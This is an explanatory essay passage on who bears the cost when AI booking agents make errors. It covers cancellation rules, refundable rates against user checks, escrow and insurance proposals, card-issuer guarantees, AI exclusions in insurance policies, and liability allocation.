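Nonrefundable rooms need checking mainly because nobody can undo a mistake. If the Florida hotel had offered free cancellation, a missed error might have taken the traveller half an hour to fix instead of costing $600, and a two-minute check would have been worthwhile only if the agent made mistakes far more often. Cancellation rights, holds and refundable rates all lower the missed-error cost. A guarantee or an insurance policy protects the traveller, but it moves the loss to someone else without reducing it.

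### Time to cancel

In the US, the *Customer Service Plan* (2026) section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel it within 24 hours without penalty. The rule applies only to bookings made at least a week before departure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* (2013) covers foreign airlines as well as American ones.

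The right to cancel lets an agent act without waiting for approval, but the user still has to check what it did. An agent that finds a cheap fare at 10:13 can buy it at once, even if its user is in a meeting until noon, and she can check the ticket that evening. The check still takes her two minutes, but it may be a better one because the agent has probably booked the hotel by then too. Comparing the hotel with the flight reveals the Naples mistake, and that comparison is hard to make when approving them one at a time.

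The conditions exclude many trips. A traveller who asks on Tuesday for a hotel and flight that weekend is booking too late for the rule to apply. The duty falls on airlines, so if an agent buys from an online travel agency, the refund may depend on the agency's own terms. Southwest's *Customer Service Plan* promises a full refund only for an "unchanged" reservation, so an agent that changes a flight after booking it could lose the user's right to a refund without the user noticing. The rule doesn't apply to hotels, so it wouldn't have helped with the room in Florida.

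The 24-hour rule is also a regulation that the department can change. According to Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection*, the department extended its policy of not enforcing some refund rules for flights that get a new number in July 2026, and it is working on looser refund rules. The 24-hour rule was still in force that month.

The European Union has nearly the opposite arrangement. Consumers there can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose agent buys the wrong headphones can return them. But *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) excludes holiday accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date. Airline tickets are also exempt, according to the European Parliament's *Exceptions to the withdrawal right*. Since June 2026,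 online traders have had to provide a withdrawal button, but only where the right to withdraw exists. An article on Mondaq lists certain hotel bookings among the exclusions.

Buying through an intermediary doesn't necessarily give the buyer a right to withdraw. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Eighth Chamber)* (2022) applied the leisure exception to tickets bought from an agency that sells on an organiser's behalf, provided the organiser would bear the cost of a withdrawal.

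*Are there any exceptions to the Cooling-off Rule?* explains that hotels are excluded because they set aside a room that they may struggle to fill again. That is a good argument against a 14-day cooling-off period but a weaker one against 24 hours, since a hotel that gets a room back the next morning, a month before the stay, has lost very little. The American rule for flights addresses the same concern by keeping the window short and excluding bookings made close to departure. A similar rule for hotels would cover many mistakes by agents at a low cost to the seller.

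### Holds and delays

A hold is better than a right to cancel when the buyer is short of money or likely to forget, because a forgotten hold lapses. But the airline decides which to offer. American Airlines lets customers cancel within 24 hours and also offers free holds on some flights, according to the travel rewards site AwardWallet.

An agent's provider can build in a delay without the seller's help. The agent prepares a payment, tells its user, and sends the money two hours later unless she objects. This works well for an electricity bill due in a few days, but it is risky for the last room in a hotel, which someone else may book during the delay. Because the agent treats silence as consent, the delay stops only the mistakes she notices in time.

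Another option is to delay paying the agent. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of payment rules called the Agentic Risk Standard. A third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator has compared the result with a signed agreement, and returns the fee if the work fails. If the agent was hired to make slides, the fee is usually all the customer can lose. But an agent that books hotels has to spend the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, and a refunded fee of a few dollars would not cover a $600 room. For such jobs, the standard adds insurance.

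### What a refundable rate costs compared with a check

Where the law gives no right to cancel, the traveller can often buy one. Suppose the $600 room is also available at a refundable rate of $660. The agent gets one booking in fifty wrong, a two-minute check catches 80% of errors, a repair takes ten minutes, and time is worth $30 an hour. A wrong refundable booking costs half an hour, provided the traveller notices before the deadline. The average costs of protection, mistakes and repairs are then:

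| | Cost per booking |
|---|---|
| Nonrefundable, no check | $12.00 |
| Nonrefundable, two-minute check | $3.48 |
| Refundable, no check | $60.30 |

The refundable rate is far too expensive to replace checking. It adds $60, but it would be better than checking only if it added less than about $3.18, or 0.5% of the price. Even for a traveller who can't check at all, the extra $60 is worth paying only if the agent gets more than one booking in ten wrong.

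But people buy refundable rates because their plans change. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of cancelling gets back $66 on average, which more than covers the extra $60, so protection against the agent's mistakes costs nothing extra. For that traveller, a standing instruction to book only refundable rooms makes sense.

Cancellation cover for flights can have gaps. American Express sells Trip Cancel Guard, which lets a customer cancel a flight for any reason up to two full days before departure. It reimburses up to 75% when an airline credit or voucher isn't available, expires or is forfeited by the customer, so at least $100 of a $400 fare is not reimbursed. It covers only flights booked on the company's travel site, so a cheaper fare that an AI agent books elsewhere isn't covered.

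### If agents book and cancel in volume

Free cancellation costs hotels little, partly because people are often too lazy to exploit it. Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026) predicts that software will exploit it more. An agent told to save money could reserve a refundable room early, keep searching, book anything better, and cancel the worse booking just before the deadline. It could do this with ten hotels at once.

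Some people already rebook by hand. Trusted Agents cites a study of 2.2 million reservations at 628 Portuguese properties between 2022 and 2024, which estimated that 0.94% were rebookings and that they displaced €1.24 million in revenue. The loss is about €59 per rebooking, which is tolerable at that frequency. If agents made rebooking ten times as common, hotels would lose more revenue and find it harder to forecast how many guests would arrive.

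Trusted Agents sells advice to travel companies on this subject, and it offers no evidence that agents are already booking and cancelling on this scale. Still, hotels could respond by shortening cancellation windows, charging more for refundable rooms, or limiting how often one customer may cancel and rebook. Any of these would also hurt a traveller who cancels once because an agent chose the wrong Naples. A provider that wants travellers to be able to undo mistakes cheaply therefore has a reason to stop its agents from making speculative bookings.

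### Guarantees and what they leave out

In April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the industry's first commitment to protect customers from mistakes by registered agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described it in November as the only such protection from a credit card provider. The company itself is more cautious and promises the protection "in the future".

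The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover US credit cards and agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer wanted, authenticated by the customer, and the purchase must differ from that record. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express would then cover the full charge and "other reasonable charges directly incurred" because of the error. It may refuse claims where the request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice", and it can change the terms at any time.

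The Florida room would probably qualify if the Naples traveller's record listed "Naples, Italy", but if it listed only "Naples", the booking arguably matches the record and the traveller gets nothing. A noisy hotel in the right city probably wouldn't qualify either, because "quiet" is hard to verify.

The terms are less clear about what the extra charges include, and they don't mention a replacement room. In Morgan Lewis' example, a last-minute replacement costs three times the original price. The traveller pays $600 for the room in Florida and $1,800 for one in Italy, which is $1,800 more than the trip should have cost. A refund of the original charge covers a third of that. If the traveller misses a wedding because of the mistake, there may be no extra charge to claim for.

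Morgan Lewis points out that an agent's provider may offer only a credit towards a future trip, which is unlikely to appeal to a stranded traveller. The firm also recommends deciding who will answer travellers' calls. Someone at the wrong hotel at midnight needs a room more urgently than a refund, and a provider with staff on duty may be able to find one before the loss grows. Such help lowers the total cost of the missed error, while a refund weeks later only transfers it to the provider.

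### Insurance

Under Hua and colleagues' standard, an insurer sets a premium for each risky job and may require the agent's operator to post a deposit. If the customer agrees to pay the premium, the insurer's signature can replace hers when the money is released. But she still has to approve the premium, which for a small purchase could take as long as checking the purchase itself.

In a simulation of 5,000 transactions, the average chance of losing the customer's money was 15%, far higher than anyone should accept from a booking agent. When the premium equalled the insurer's expected loss, customers insured 45% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, not counting the premiums they paid. But the insurer went bankrupt, because a premium that only breaks even on average leaves no reserve for above-average losses. At double the premium, customers insured 13% of transactions and their losses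 fell by 24%. The deposits also prevented between 12% and 23% of failures, since some risky jobs never went ahead. Because the rates and rules of behaviour were invented, the results illustrate the trade-off but can't predict its size.

More immediately, many businesses that deploy agents have relied on insurance policies that covered AI mistakes only because nothing in them excluded AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers are ending this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the industry's standard wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says the main exclusion is optional for insurers and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *Industry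 moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have since moved from discussing exclusions to using them.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition covers the language model inside almost any booking agent. But even without these exclusions, a general liability policy would rarely have paid for the wrong hotel, because mistakenly booking a room in Florida injures nobody and damages no property.

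A concierge company needs errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from faulty services. Fenwick reports that some insurers that sell it refuse to cover what an AI system produces or decides, while others offer AI cover limited to listed situations. The restriction may be in a definition rather than an obvious exclusion, so a company might discover it only when it makes a claim.

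Insurers told Fenwick's side of the market that they find AI losses hard to model and worry about many losses happening at once. That worry is reasonable because a bad software update could send thousands of customers to the wrong city in one afternoon, whereas human clerks make different mistakes on different days.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

One long-standing view is that whoever could have prevented a wrong booking at the lowest cost should pay for it. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The argument is more about preventing future mistakes than about fairness. A party that pays for errors will prevent those that are cheaper to prevent than to pay for, and nobody else needs to work out which ones they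 are.

Holding the provider liable works well for a fault that it can fix once for everybody. Suppose a provider's agent makes a million hotel bookings a year and confuses two towns with the same name in one of every thousand. At $600 each, the thousand mistakes cost $600,000. Software that compares the hotel's country with the flight's destination might cost $50,000 to build. If every customer spent two minutes checking instead, their time would be worth $1 million a year. They would catch other errors too, but they would miss some of the confused towns. The provider should clearly build the software. But if its terms limit its liability to $20 a booking, the mistakes cost it only $20,000, so it saves money by not fixing the fault.

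Now suppose the traveller lives in Atlanta, has not yet arranged transport, and has typed only "a quiet hotel in Naples". No software can find out which Naples they mean, but the traveller can make it clear by typing one more word, so on the simplest version of the argument the traveller should pay.

That puts too little of the loss on the provider. The traveller can resolve the ambiguity most easily but may not realise there is one, while the provider can easily detect it with a list of place names. So the provider should bear the loss if its agent guesses, and the traveller should bear it if the agent asks "Italy or Florida?" and the traveller answers wrongly. A general request to confirm the booking shouldn't shift the loss to the traveller, because it leaves the traveller to find the problem.

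*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports dividing responsibility in this way. When several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. It argues that the person who approves the last step is currently exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty component that caused the error is not. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division for certified agents. Providers would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permission, and users for knowingly overriding required warnings. Providers of high-risk agents might also have to carry insurance or post a bond.

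Banks can't easily prevent this kind of error. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. American Express avoids that problem by covering only purchases for which it has received the customer's request.

### Careless users and cautious providers

A traveller with a full guarantee has less reason to check a booking. At the error rates given earlier, four bookings in a thousand are wrong when customers check, compared with twenty when they don't. If the provider refunds $600 for each wrong booking, its average cost rises from $2.40 to $12 a booking when customers stop checking to save a dollar's worth of time. Customers may also give the agent riskier tasks. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, a classic analysis of accident law, shows that people who don't bear the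 losses from an activity tend to do too much of it.

Leaving part of the loss with the customer restores some of their incentive to check. For this booking, a two-minute check becomes worthwhile to the traveller once they must pay about the first $68 of a loss. They may already have enough reason to check, since a refund doesn't make up for the lost weekend or the hours on the phone. The objection is stronger for a business buying supplies, which may care about little except the money.

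Liability can also make providers too cautious. A provider that must pay whenever its agent guesses will be tempted to have it ask about everything, and customers will soon stop reading the questions. Other providers may not offer the service at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building them.

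Some companies already restrict how agents pay, though not necessarily because of liability for mistakes. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them. The payments company Stripe uses one-time virtual cards to let agents' purchases go through, but merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

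Price is an obstacle for guarantees too. A provider whose agent gets 2% of $600 bookings wrong would need $12 a booking just to cover refunds on unchecked rooms, so two bookings a month would use up more than a $20 subscription. It could reasonably respond by guaranteeing only refundable rooms, or only bookings the customer has checked. But a high price isn't necessarily an overcharge, because if the agent is wrong that often, customers without a guarantee already lose $12 a booking on average. A provider could cover its refunds by charging $1.20 for the same guarantee only if its agent got no more than about one in 500 bookings wrong, so the price would give customers some idea of the error rate, which providers don't publish.
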